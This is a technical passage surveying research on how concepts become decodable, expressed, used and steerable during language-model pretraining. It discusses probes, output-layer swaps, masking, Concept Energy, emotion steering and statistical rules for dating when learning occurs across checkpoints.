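Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used the probes themselves to track this kind of movement. They worked with MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained for 2 million steps from five seeds. Scores on many tasks were already nearly final at step 20,000, the first public checkpoint after the start, so they repeated the early training and saved 29 checkpoints of their own for each seed. With the 29 public checkpoints for each seed, this gave 290 models.

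They trained a linear probe on every model for each of nine tasks, or 2,610 probes in all. The tasks covered parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, the meanings of individual words, named entities, coreference, topic, sentiment, question answering and whether one sentence follows from another. Each probe also learned how much weight to give each layer.

A probe for several labels has several lists of weights, which together span a subspace, the set of directions that the probe uses. To compare two probes, the researchers took perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and put them in the columns of matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^{T} Q_B$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces:

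$$\theta_i = \arccos(\sigma_i).$$

An angle of 0° means that the two subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that the paired directions are perpendicular. If each probe uses only one direction, this is the ordinary angle between two lines.

Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the subspaces turned by about 45° from each checkpoint to the next. Five such turns in unrelated directions would leave the subspace about 80° from where it started, and the frozen probe in the example above would fall to 64%. Near the end of training, the subspaces still turned by 5° to 20° between checkpoints, although the scores had almost stopped changing. Description length for parts of speech also kept falling after the F1 score had levelled off, so the representation was still improving in a way that F1 did not measure.

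The late checkpoints were about 70,000 steps apart on average and the early ones about 700, so the slowdown per step was much greater than the angles suggest. Some of the movement may also come from the probes, since many directions can separate the same labels about equally well. Training two probes on different halves of the data at one checkpoint would show how large an angle can arise without any change in the model.

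The angles between seeds were above 80° at every step. Two random directions in BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states are typically about 88° apart. A probe frozen on one seed would therefore be nearly useless on another, even though the two models had similar scores.

The most useful layers also changed during training. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the probes for all nine tasks relied mostly on the lower half of the model. The most useful layers then shifted upwards until about step 10,000. A curve of probe scores from one fixed layer could rise or fall because of this shift alone.

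Linear probes can also miss a concept. For question answering, the scores mostly stayed around the 50% expected from guessing, but the description length still fell during training. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing relevant.

### Predicting benchmark success

A different kind of probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* because developers want to test a model often while it trains, but generating thousands of long answers is slow.

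At one checkpoint, the researchers had the model answer each training question eight times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the hidden states for the question alone. For later questions and checkpoints, the model only has to read the question. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this cut an evaluation from about 47 minutes to 3. The saving comes only after collecting the answers and training the probe.

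A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six benchmarks, a linear probe reached only 0.58, no better than a prediction based on the model's loss. The best probe tested, a small transformer that takes in hidden states from every layer, reached 0.79.

This probe also works on later checkpoints without retraining. One trained at step 200,000 of Olmo 3 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by step 2,627,000. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between hidden states and success hardly changes during training.

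Another explanation is that some questions are hard for every checkpoint. The probe could learn to recognise these questions, and its ranking would then hold up however the model changed. A probe that saw only the text of the questions would help to test this. The experiment with damaged checkpoints gives the idea some support. Adding random noise to the weights lowered the model's average score from 0.50 to 0.29, but lowered the predicted average only from 0.52 to 0.46. The AUROC stayed near 0.76, so the probe could still rank the questions. However, it predicted less than a third of the fall in the average score, and a learning curve needs that average to be accurate.

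Even a perfect probe of this kind would not identify concepts, because it is trained to predict whether an answer is correct, and most benchmark questions mix several skills. Running it separately on each concept's questions in a library would estimate the model's accuracy on that concept with less computation than scoring the model's own answers. But it would save almost no time on the cabinet items, because comparing "is" with "are" already takes only one pass through the model.

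## When a concept is encoded, expressed and used

He and colleagues found that at step 512 of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model chose correctly between "are" and "is" on 50% of the cabinet items, which is chance, while a linear probe on the same hidden states predicted whether the subject was plural with 93% accuracy. The question "Had the model learned grammatical number by step 512?" is therefore poorly defined, because "learned" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

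### Four claims

| Claim | Test | Example with the cabinet items | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Train a linear probe on the hidden states | The probe identifies plural subjects among new nouns | Whether the model does anything with the information |
| Expressed | Score the model's own answers | The model prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" | Which part of the hidden state the answer depends on |
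| Used | Remove the information from the hidden states and let the model continue | The preference for "are" disappears | Whether the removal also damaged something else |
| Steerable | Add a vector for the concept to the hidden states | The model switches to "are" after "The key to the cabinet" | Whether the model normally works this way |

A claim that a model uses a concept has to specify which part of the hidden state it uses. If the model answers correctly, something inside it must carry the information, but not necessarily the direction that a linear probe found. Removing that direction may leave the answer unchanged because the model relies on another one.

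A concept can be decodable without being expressed, used or steerable. For instance, a probe can often recover a label from an untrained model whose later layers have not learned to respond to it. Steering can also produce the expected output through a mechanism that the model never otherwise uses, as may happen when a large enough change to the activations produces angry text.

### Three ways for a margin to change

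A token's score is the dot product of its row in the output layer with the last hidden state $h$. If $r$ is the row for "are" minus the row for "is", the margin on a plural item is $m = h \cdot r$. Between two checkpoints it changes by

$$\Delta m = \Delta h \cdot r + h \cdot \Delta r + \Delta h \cdot \Delta r.$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the output layer, and the third from both changing together. He et al. write this split for a single token's score, and subtracting one token's split from another's gives the split for the margin.

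In this invented example, each hidden state has only two numbers, and the second is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $h$ for a plural item | (1, 2) | (1, 2.5) |
| Row difference $r$ | (-0.5, 0) | (-0.5, 0.4) |
| Margin for "are" | -0.5 | 0.5 |

The margin rises by 1, of which the hidden-state term contributes 0, the output-layer term 0.8 and the joint term 0.2. At the earlier checkpoint, the output layer ignores the second number, so the model answers "is" to everything and scores 50%. A linear probe would read the second number and score 100% at both checkpoints. A curve of the model's answers would show it learning grammatical number between the two checkpoints, although the hidden state already distinguished plural from singular at the earlier one.

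### Swapping output layers

Researchers can test for this by taking the hidden states from one checkpoint and scoring them with the output layer from another. If $t$ is the checkpoint that supplies the hidden state and $s$ the one that supplies the output layer, the margin is

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot r^{(s)}.$$

In the invented example, scoring the earlier hidden state with the later output layer gives a margin of $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$, so swapping the output layer alone corrects the answer.

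He and colleagues tried the output layers of all the other intermediate checkpoints in their sample. For the results below, they chose the best layer on half the items and scored it on the other half. The table lists the sets where a probe on the untrained model scored within 10 percentage points of chance, so that a later high score reflects training.

| Model and items | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own answers, step 512 | Best other output layer, step 512 | Own answers, step 2,000 |
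|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, cabinet items | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, more varied agreement items | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, cabinet items | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 1B, more varied agreement items | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |

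Number was clearly decodable before the models expressed it. But swapping in a different output layer at step 512 did not help, and none of the intermediate output layers tested could read number from those hidden states. The invented example is therefore too simple, because a slow output layer can't be the whole explanation. The hidden states probably also had to change before the model could answer correctly.

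The probe's lead over the answers was also short for simple agreement. Pythia's answers had improved by the next public checkpoint, at step 1,000, so the checkpoints are too far apart to show how many steps the lead lasted. For "himself" and "herself", the probe and the answers improved together, so the lead doesn't appear for every concept.

In the last row of the table, the probe may have relied on the form of the first verb. In "The author that admires the senators", for example, "admires" already shows that the subject is singular. The model's answers were well below chance, which suggests that it often matched the next verb to "senators". Even at the end of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were still only 75% correct on these items, while the probe was at 100%. The correct verb was never the model's top prediction from the whole vocabulary.

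A gap between the accuracy of a probe and the accuracy of the model's answers can be uninterpretable if the probe already scores high on the untrained model. In another task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to name who receives an object, as in "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the answer is "Jane". In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a probe predicted whether the recipient was the first or the second name with 92.8% accuracy before any training, presumably because random weights preserve enough information about the order of the names. The probe was far more accurate than the answers early in training, but most of that lead existed before training began.

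### Does the output layer lag behind?

Swaps did help with ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, He and colleagues fed the billion-parameter Pythia's hidden states from step 256 into its output layer from step 1,000. The average loss fell by 1.50 nats, so the right tokens became about 4.5 times as probable. With hidden states from step 512, the same output layer lowered the loss by 0.15 nats.

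These averages come mostly from kinds of text that Pythia rarely saw in training. Only 2.3% of the test tokens were English, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training text. On the English part, using the step-1,000 output layer on the step-256 hidden states raised the loss by 0.73 nats. The best output layer for English, from step 512, lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats. The output layer therefore lagged behind the hidden states, but hardly at all in English.

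On the cabinet items, the billion-parameter model's own output layer at step 1,000 scored 80.0%, while the final output layer scored 92.5% on the same hidden states. He and colleagues then used the Procrustes alignment described earlier to rotate the final output layer to match the step-1,000 one. This should have made the comparison fairer if the two layers differed mainly in their coordinates, but accuracy fell to 56.6%.

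The rotation has to fit about 50,000 rows at once, whereas agreement depends only on the difference between "are" and "is". A good overall fit can still turn that difference away from the direction that encodes grammatical number, so the fall to 56.6% doesn't establish that the final output layer offered no benefit. But the gain to 92.5% depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is weak evidence that the hidden states needed only a better output layer. The evidence from next-token prediction is stronger, because the best output layers for that task stayed nearly the same under alignment.

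### When the output layer reorganises

To find out when the output layer itself changes most, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows instead of to hidden states. This needs the saved weights but no text. Each feature is then a direction shared by a group of tokens.

They tracked six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as shifts in the strength of the features and rotations of their directions. They combined these into a score that is high only when several happen together. To test whether the changes coincided by chance, they shifted each of the six curves in time by a random amount and recalculated the score, repeating this 200 times.

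In all three Pythia models tested, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). The shifted curves rarely produced such a strong peak ($p = 0.005$ for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest), and 20 of the 21 crosscoders fitted to Pythia gave the same window. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 changed most at 1% to 3% of training, but its peak did not stand out clearly from the shifted versions ($p = 0.12$), so the evidence for a distinct period of reorganisation comes only from Pythia.

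The rows also became better organised by meaning at about this time. By step 1,000, simple classifiers could use the rows of the 160-million-parameter Pythia to recognise all 35 WordNet categories tested. Most of the improvement came after step 128.

This timing complicates using a model's answers to date when it learned a concept, because models of this kind also begin to learn gender agreement around then. A date from this period could reflect a change in the output layer, the hidden states or both. Continuous scores such as the margin have the same problem, because they also depend on the output layer.

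### Training the output layer at different speeds

Swaps can't show what would have happened if the output layer had learned faster. To test this, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order. They differed mainly in the output layer's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves that layer's weights. One run used a quarter of the normal rate, one the normal rate and one four times that rate. A fourth run kept the normal rate but halved the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak.

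| Output layer's learning rate | Step at which the median feature peaked | Gap between probe and answers closed by | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times normal | 128 | step 2,048 | 3.41 nats |
| Normal | 64 | step 1,024 | 3.38 nats |
| 4 times normal | 32 | step 1,024 | 3.37 nats |
| Normal, shorter warm-up | 64 | step 1,024 | 3.35 nats |

Raising the learning rate made the output layer's features peak earlier and shrank the early gap between the probe and the model's answers. Swapping output layers between checkpoints gave consistent results. In the run with the lowest learning rate, replacing the step 256 output layer with the one from step 512 lowered the loss on step 256 hidden states by 0.91 nats. In the run with the highest learning rate, each checkpoint's own output layer gave the lowest loss on its hidden states.

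The effect on early scores was large. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but by the end all four losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Much of the early difference between those two runs may have been in how quickly the output layer developed, though someone comparing them at that point would have thought that one model was learning much faster.

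He and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary with the seed. The models shared starting weights and data, which removes some of that uncertainty, and several measurements support the same conclusion. Still, each fourfold increase in learning rate moved the median peak by only one saved checkpoint.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to larger models, because the output layer held about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in the billion-parameter Pythia. The probe predicted how common the next token would be, in four classes, so the experiment didn't test grammatical number. From step 2,048 onwards the model's own answers did better than the probe, so the probe was missing some of the available information. Because the layers train together, changing the learning rate of the output layer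 also changed the hidden states. The runs show that how fast the output layer learns can affect the gap, but not how much of the agreement gap in Pythia came from it.

### Removing what the model might use

A common test of whether a model uses a concept, developed by Elazar and colleagues, is to find the direction that a probe reads, remove it from the hidden states and measure how the model's answers change. He and colleagues ran a similar test on the billion-parameter Pythia at step 1,000, but started from directions in the output layer instead of a probe. They used half of the cabinet items to find the eight crosscoder features that contributed most to the correct margin under the final output layer. They then removed those features' directions from the hidden states and tested the model on the other half.

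Accuracy with the model's own output layer fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the hidden state's length. So a small part of the hidden state carried all the information the model used to choose between "is" and "are". The same method gave no clear result on a version of the task about who receives an object, where accuracy was below chance even before the edit.

The agreement result is less surprising than it looks, because the margin at the last hidden state is $h \cdot r$, so removing the direction $r$ must reduce every margin to zero. Any concept that a model expresses will pass this kind of test if the researcher finds the right direction. The result does show that features chosen with the final output layer also mattered to the output layer at step 1,000. But it doesn't identify which earlier layers computed the subject's number, or how. That requires removing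 information at an earlier layer and running the rest of the model. A control should remove equally large random directions, because any damage to a hidden state can lower accuracy.

### Keeping only what the predictions need

The opposite test is to keep only a small part of the hidden state and check whether the model's predictions stay the same. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) ran this test at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven models. These were three small Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that fill in missing words.

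They first split each hidden state into components with a standard method, such as principal component analysis without centring. A mask then gives each component a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and the researchers rebuild the hidden state as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i u_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the component's direction, $u_i$ is how strongly it appears in this hidden state and $b$ is a fixed baseline. The rest of the model then continues from $\hat{h}$.

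To choose the weights, they minimise

$$\text{damage} + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

so every component has to justify its cost. For one kind of mask, the damage is the squared error in the rebuilt hidden state. For another, it is the change in the model's predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities).

| | Masks chosen to rebuild hidden states | Masks chosen to preserve predictions |
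|---|---|---|
| Share of the candidate budget kept | 73.0% | 6.6% |
| Squared error in the hidden state | 0.215 | 0.959 |
| Change in predictions, relative to the original loss | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 0.37 | 0.80 |

The numbers are medians over the seven models. The candidate budget is about half the number of entries in a hidden state. For a model whose hidden states have 1,024 entries, the budget is 513 components, and 6.6% of it equals about 34 components at full weight. Replacing every hidden state with the average one would give an error of 1. The masks that preserved predictions had an error of almost 1, yet they barely changed what the models predicted.

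Most of the variation in a hidden state therefore seems to matter little for the next token, at least in these small models. A linear probe can find a concept anywhere in the hidden state, including in the large part that hardly affects the model's next-token prediction.

The contrast between 73.0% and 6.6% is probably exaggerated, though. Both masks used the same penalty $\lambda$, but the two kinds of damage are measured in different units, so the penalty may have had a stronger effect on one mask than on the other. Bernas and colleagues say this scaling may have contributed to the contrast. They tested only one penalty, so they can't say how many components each mask would need for the same change in predictions.

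The components that survive don't necessarily correspond to named concepts either. One component might mix grammatical number with punctuation, and number might be spread over several components. The study also preserves predictions in general text. To find out whether the model uses number, a library's builder could instead choose a mask that preserves only the margin between "are" and "is" on some cabinet items, then test the mask on other cabinet items with new nouns.

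Despite the title's question, the researchers don't report when concepts became sufficient. They didn't set a threshold or match components from one checkpoint to the next. In Pythia, the masks changed predictions more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones, but this whole-model trend can't be tied to any single concept.

### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues start from a concept instead. Their measure, Concept Energy, builds on the share of the loss gradient that lies along a linear probe's directions, which came up earlier in connection with loss share:

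$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^{T} g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient at one token, both sums run over many tokens, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions.

A random set of $k$ directions in a hidden state with $d$ entries captures a share of $k/d$ on average, so the researchers compare the two shares:

$$\text{Optimization Engagement} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}.$$

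A score of 0 means no more than a random set would capture, and each extra point means twice as much. They repeat the calculation with a probe trained on random labels and subtract the result:

$$\text{Concept Energy} = \text{Engagement}_{\text{real}} - \text{Engagement}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose a probe uses 16 of the 2,048 possible directions, so that chance is 0.78%. If its directions capture 3.12% of the gradient, its engagement is 2. If the control captures 1.56%, its engagement is 1, and Concept Energy is $2 - 1 = 1$. The loss is twice as sensitive to the directions of the real concept as to those of the control. Subtracting the control's engagement matters because a probe trained on little data can have a misleadingly high engagement. When the researchers cut the data for part-of-speech probes, peak engagement rose to 1.7 to 3.1 times its normal value, while peak Concept Energy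 hardly changed.

They measured this at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models for the 12 concepts described earlier. For each concept, they compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in selectivity. The energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and for 9 of 12 in the billion-parameter model. A natural interpretation is that the loss first pushes on a concept's directions and the concept then becomes easier to decode.

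The order depends heavily on which moment represents the energy curve, however:

| Moment chosen from the energy curve | 410M: earlier, same time, later | 1B: earlier, same time, later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest peak | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

About 45% of the energy curves had more than one peak, and choosing the first favours early dates. By the last measure, there is almost no sign that energy generally comes first. Wang and colleagues reasonably chose the first peak because their hypothesis was about the first time the loss engages with a concept, but this means the figures of 11 and 9 support only a narrow claim about the first peak.

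Even a reliable order would not prove that the energy peak caused the concept to become decodable. Both could result from something else, such as the model learning to tell more words apart. High energy can also be a result of learning the concept. Once later layers start to rely on a direction, small changes along it affect the loss more, so the gradient there may grow. A probe's directions can also encode features that merely correlate with the concept. Wang and colleagues say that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model relies on a concept. A causal test would have to interfere with training, for instance by blocking the gradient along a concept's directions and checking whether the concept becomes decodable later than in a run with random directions blocked.

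They also compared the measure with the model's answers for subject-verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Decodability rose fastest at about step 297, energy peaked at about step 357, and accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose fastest at about step 1,414. The first two steps are close enough to count as simultaneous, so energy didn't come first here. The delay before the answers improved fits what He and colleagues found, but the probe and the answers were tested on different sentences, so some of the delay may be because the BLiMP sentences were harder.

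A model can also stop expressing something in its answers and still keep the information, as happened with word frequency. The smaller model's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256, and the larger model's at step 128. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies as the models learned to use context, but frequency stayed decodable the whole time.

### When steering starts to work

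Steering needs more than a decodable concept, because the researcher must find a vector that changes the model's output in the intended way. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Crystal, the LLM360 model trained in three stages. The study tried to steer checkpoints taken every 15,000 steps towards six emotions.

For anger, the researchers used short scenarios written by ChatGPT, such as someone cutting into a queue, and paired them with scenarios for other emotions. They ran each checkpoint on both scenarios in each pair and subtracted one final hidden state from the other. They took the direction in which these differences varied most as the vector for anger. They then multiplied the vector by 40 and added it to the hidden states in the top ten layers while the model generated a reply. ChatGPT rated how angry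 the reply was.

| Target | When steering began to work in Crystal |
|---|---|
| Anger | About 68% of the way through training |
| Fear | Also early, compared with the other emotions |
| Sadness, surprise, disgust | Later, with weaker effects |
| Correct answers on OpenBookQA and RACE | Late in training |
| Correct answers on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge | Only at the final checkpoint |

The paper describes no separate starting point for happiness, the sixth emotion. The vector for anger had no noticeable effect before the 68% mark, and then its effect grew quickly. Earlier checkpoints could already write angry text when prompted, so Crystal could express anger well before this method could steer it. If every training step used the same number of tokens, the 68% mark falls at about 940 billion tokens, in the middle of the second stage, so a change of training data at a stage boundary is unlikely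 to explain the sudden growth.

For the reasoning tests, the researchers built vectors from questions paired with right and wrong answers. Adding these vectors made early checkpoints less accurate and later ones more accurate. She and colleagues note that such a vector may represent something particular to the questions in one dataset rather than truth in general.

The dates apply to fine-tuned versions of the checkpoints. Crystal's raw checkpoints often couldn't hold a conversation. When told "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore", one replied with news about a music album. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on a small set of dialogues before steering it. Better general ability might explain why later checkpoints were easier to steer, but it doesn't obviously explain the sudden change for anger, because the fine-tuned checkpoints' accuracy on ARC Challenge rose only from 43.0%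 to 43.9% between 63% and 70% of training.

The ratings are another source of uncertainty. ChatGPT rated each reply by comparing it with a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned final model. CrystalChat's reply counted as 10 out of 10, so a checkpoint that expressed anger differently could have been rated too low.

Steering can also fail because the researcher used a poor vector. The direction in which the differences vary most may not be the direction for anger, particularly early in training. Before 48% of training, the anger vector aligned little with the hidden states of new scenarios in any layer. Near the point where steering began to work, the vector changed sharply from one checkpoint to the next. This fits the researchers' view that emotions became easier to separate along a single direction. Another vector, such as one from a linear probe, might have worked earlier.

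The strength of the steering also matters. She and colleagues used the same multiplier at every checkpoint, although hidden states can grow or shrink during training. In their examples from CrystalChat, steering towards happiness in only the top five or seven layers had little effect, while the same multiplier in eleven layers produced a delighted reply to an insult. Testing several multipliers at each checkpoint would help distinguish concepts that can't yet be steered from those that only need a larger multiplier.

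## Dating when a concept is learned

To date when a model learned a concept, the researcher has to choose a rule, such as "the first checkpoint that scores at least 0.80", and different rules can give different dates for the same learning curve. The curve below shows made-up scores on 200 items that test one concept. Each item has two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.50 on average.

| Training step | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 |
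|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

### Rules for choosing the date

In the next table, $s(t)$ is the score at step $t$, $c$ is the score from guessing, and $s(T)$ is the score at the last checkpoint. Every rule except the steepest rise gives the first checkpoint that meets its condition.

| Rule | Condition | Date for the invented curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | $s(t) \ge 0.80$ | Between steps 256 and 512 |
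| Small margin above chance | $s(t) \ge c + 0.05$ | Between steps 128 and 256 |
| Half the final score | $s(t) \ge 0.5\,s(T)$ | Step 64 or earlier |
| Half the rise above chance | $\frac{s(t)-c}{s(T)-c} \ge 0.5$ | Between steps 256 and 512 |
| Steepest rise | Largest $\frac{s(t_{i+1})-s(t_i)}{\ln t_{i+1}-\ln t_i}$ | Step 362 |
| Fixed score, held for two checkpoints | $s(t_i) \ge 0.80$ and $s(t_{i+1}) \ge 0.80$ | Between steps 256 and 512 |

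The 80% rule is the easiest to apply. The model scores 71% at step 256 and 93% at step 512, so it passed 80% between those steps. But the rule requires more learning when questions have more answer options. With two options, 80% is 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and with four options it is 73% of the way. The rule also gives no date for a concept if the model's score levels off at 75%.

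Such a concept can be dated to the first checkpoint that reaches a set fraction of the final score, but only after correcting for guessing. Half of the final score of 0.95 is 0.475, which is below chance, so the first checkpoint passes before the model has learned anything. Subtracting the chance level from both the checkpoint's score and the final score fixes this. The five checkpoints then reach 0%, 4%, 47%, 96% and 100% of the rise from chance to the final score, and the first to pass 50% is step 512.

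Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, make a similar correction when they average Portuguese benchmarks that have different chance levels:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{random score}}.$$

On this scale, step 256 scores 42 and step 512 scores 86. These scores have the advantage of not depending on the final checkpoint. When a date is based on the halfway point, a late change in accuracy can move it. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy in all but the largest models dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If the invented curve later fell to 0.75, its halfway point would fall from 0.725 to 0.625, and the date would move earlier, to between steps 128 and 256.

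The steepest-rise rule needs no threshold. The score rises by 0.19 between steps 128 and 256 and by 0.22 between steps 256 and 512. Both intervals span one doubling, so the later one is steeper, and the rule dates learning to its midpoint in log time, step 362 ($\sqrt{256 \times 512}$). If the slope were measured per training step, the earlier interval would be steeper because it is half as long.

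Wang and colleagues use this rule in their study of Concept Energy. If two intervals tie, they take the earlier one, and if the score never rises, they give no date. They treat two events as simultaneous when their dates differ by less than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which is half the usual gap between their checkpoints on a log scale. This tolerance is sensible because a date such as step 362 only labels an interval between checkpoints.

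They also average the dates over a model's layers, which can produce a date when little was happening. In the billion-parameter Pythia, linear probes for how common a token is improved fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of 14 layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. Averaging those 13 dates in log time with equal weights gives about step 250. (Wang and colleagues give more weight to layers with a higher peak in Concept Energy, so their own average is somewhat different.)

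Requiring the score to hold for several checkpoints protects against a lucky result but needs more data from after the change. If the rule required three checkpoints above 80%, the invented curve would have no date, because it ends after two such checkpoints.

Corrêa and colleagues look for benchmarks that are informative early in training by measuring how many tokens a model needs to beat each benchmark's baseline by 5%. They tested checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11.5 trillion tokens. On some older Portuguese benchmarks, which require written answers, the model needed from 755 billion to more than a trillion tokens. On most benchmarks in a new suite, where it only ranks given answers, it needed 94 to 660 billion. The two suites also differ in content, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

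A small margin marks the start of learning, while the 80% rule marks a point nearer its end, so the two can give different dates for the same curve and both be right. The choice also affects comparisons between models, since Liu and colleagues found a consistent order across models only when they used a fixed threshold.

### How many items a date needs

If 200 independent items have a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the score is

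$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or nearly 3 percentage points. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 75% would therefore score 80% or more about 6% of the time.

Small margins are riskier, because a checkpoint that only guesses scores at least 55% about 9% of the time. With ten such checkpoints and independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 55% is about 61%. Requiring two checkpoints in a row to reach 55% cuts this to about 7%. The reduction is probably smaller in practice, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar answers to the same items.

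A researcher can measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap. Software draws 200 items at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the curve and its date from the new set. It repeats this 1,000 times. Each new set has to stay the same across checkpoints, because every checkpoint was tested on the same questions.

For the invented curve, a normal approximation suggests that the 80% rule would give the same interval in more than 99% of draws. The halfway rule would move the date to the previous interval in about a third of draws, because the score of 0.71 at step 256 is close to the required 0.725. The steepest-rise rule would move the date from step 362 to step 181 in roughly a quarter to a third of draws, depending on how consistently the model answers each item. The 80% rule does well here mainly because no checkpoint scored close to 80%, and another curve could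 favour a different rule.

The 320 cabinet items aren't independent, since each noun appears in 16 of them. If the results for two items with the same noun have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is

$$1 + 15 \times 0.2 = 4$$

times as large as for independent items, so the set is worth only about 80 independent items. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole nouns, keeping all 16 of a noun's items together.

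### What happened between checkpoints

The scores at steps 256 and 512 can't show exactly when the model passed 80% between them, however many items are used. Linear interpolation in log time puts the crossing at about step 340, but the real curve could have crossed 80% at any point in that interval. A date should therefore give both ends of the interval.

The spacing between checkpoints can add more uncertainty to a date than the choice of test documents does. Wang and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter Pythia came closest to plain word frequencies at step 256. They checked this by drawing new sets of test documents 1,000 times, and got the same checkpoint every time. But the neighbouring checkpoints were presumably steps 128 and 512, so the model could have come closest at any point between them.

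Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss early learning. If developers saved the invented model only every 1,000 steps, the curve would start at about 0.50, reach 0.95 at the next checkpoint and stay high. They could date the learning only to between steps 0 and 1,000, an interval with no midpoint in log time because zero has no logarithm. Doubling the step number each time avoids this problem early in training but leaves very large gaps later, such as the one between steps 64,000 and 128,000.

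Pythia's checkpoints are spaced logarithmically up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps, but studies often use only some of them. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on 27 of the 154 checkpoints: the early ones up to step 1,000, then step 3,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. A change between steps 3,000 and 13,000 is therefore dated only to within a factor of about four, whereas one between steps 133,000 and 143,000 is dated to within 8%.

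A second pass can narrow the wide gaps with little extra work. If the first pass shows that a concept emerged between steps 3,000 and 13,000, the researcher can test the nine public checkpoints in between. These tests must use the same items and scoring rule as the first pass.

It also helps to report dates in both steps and tokens. Step 362 is about 0.76 billion tokens in Pythia but would be nearly 6 billion in a model trained on 16 million tokens per step.

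### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

Scores can change between checkpoints even when the model has learned nothing new about the concept. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. If those scores were independent and normally distributed, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

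This is much smaller than the 3-point standard error for 200 items, but the two figures measure different kinds of error. An unlucky choice of items tends to shift the score in the same direction at neighbouring checkpoints, while noise between checkpoints makes the curve jagged. BoolQ has little error from the choice of items but a lot of noise between checkpoints.

Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with the differences between models. If $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the final scores of two models trained with similar amounts of compute, and $\bar{m}$ is the average over all the models, they define

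$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last } n \text{ checkpoints}}{\text{average over those checkpoints}}.$$

Dividing a benchmark's signal by its noise gives a ratio. To test whether this ratio is useful, researchers took models of several sizes trained on 25 datasets. For each benchmark, they measured how often small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models did. The small models agreed with the large ones more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio, with a correlation of 0.79. Signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with this agreement.

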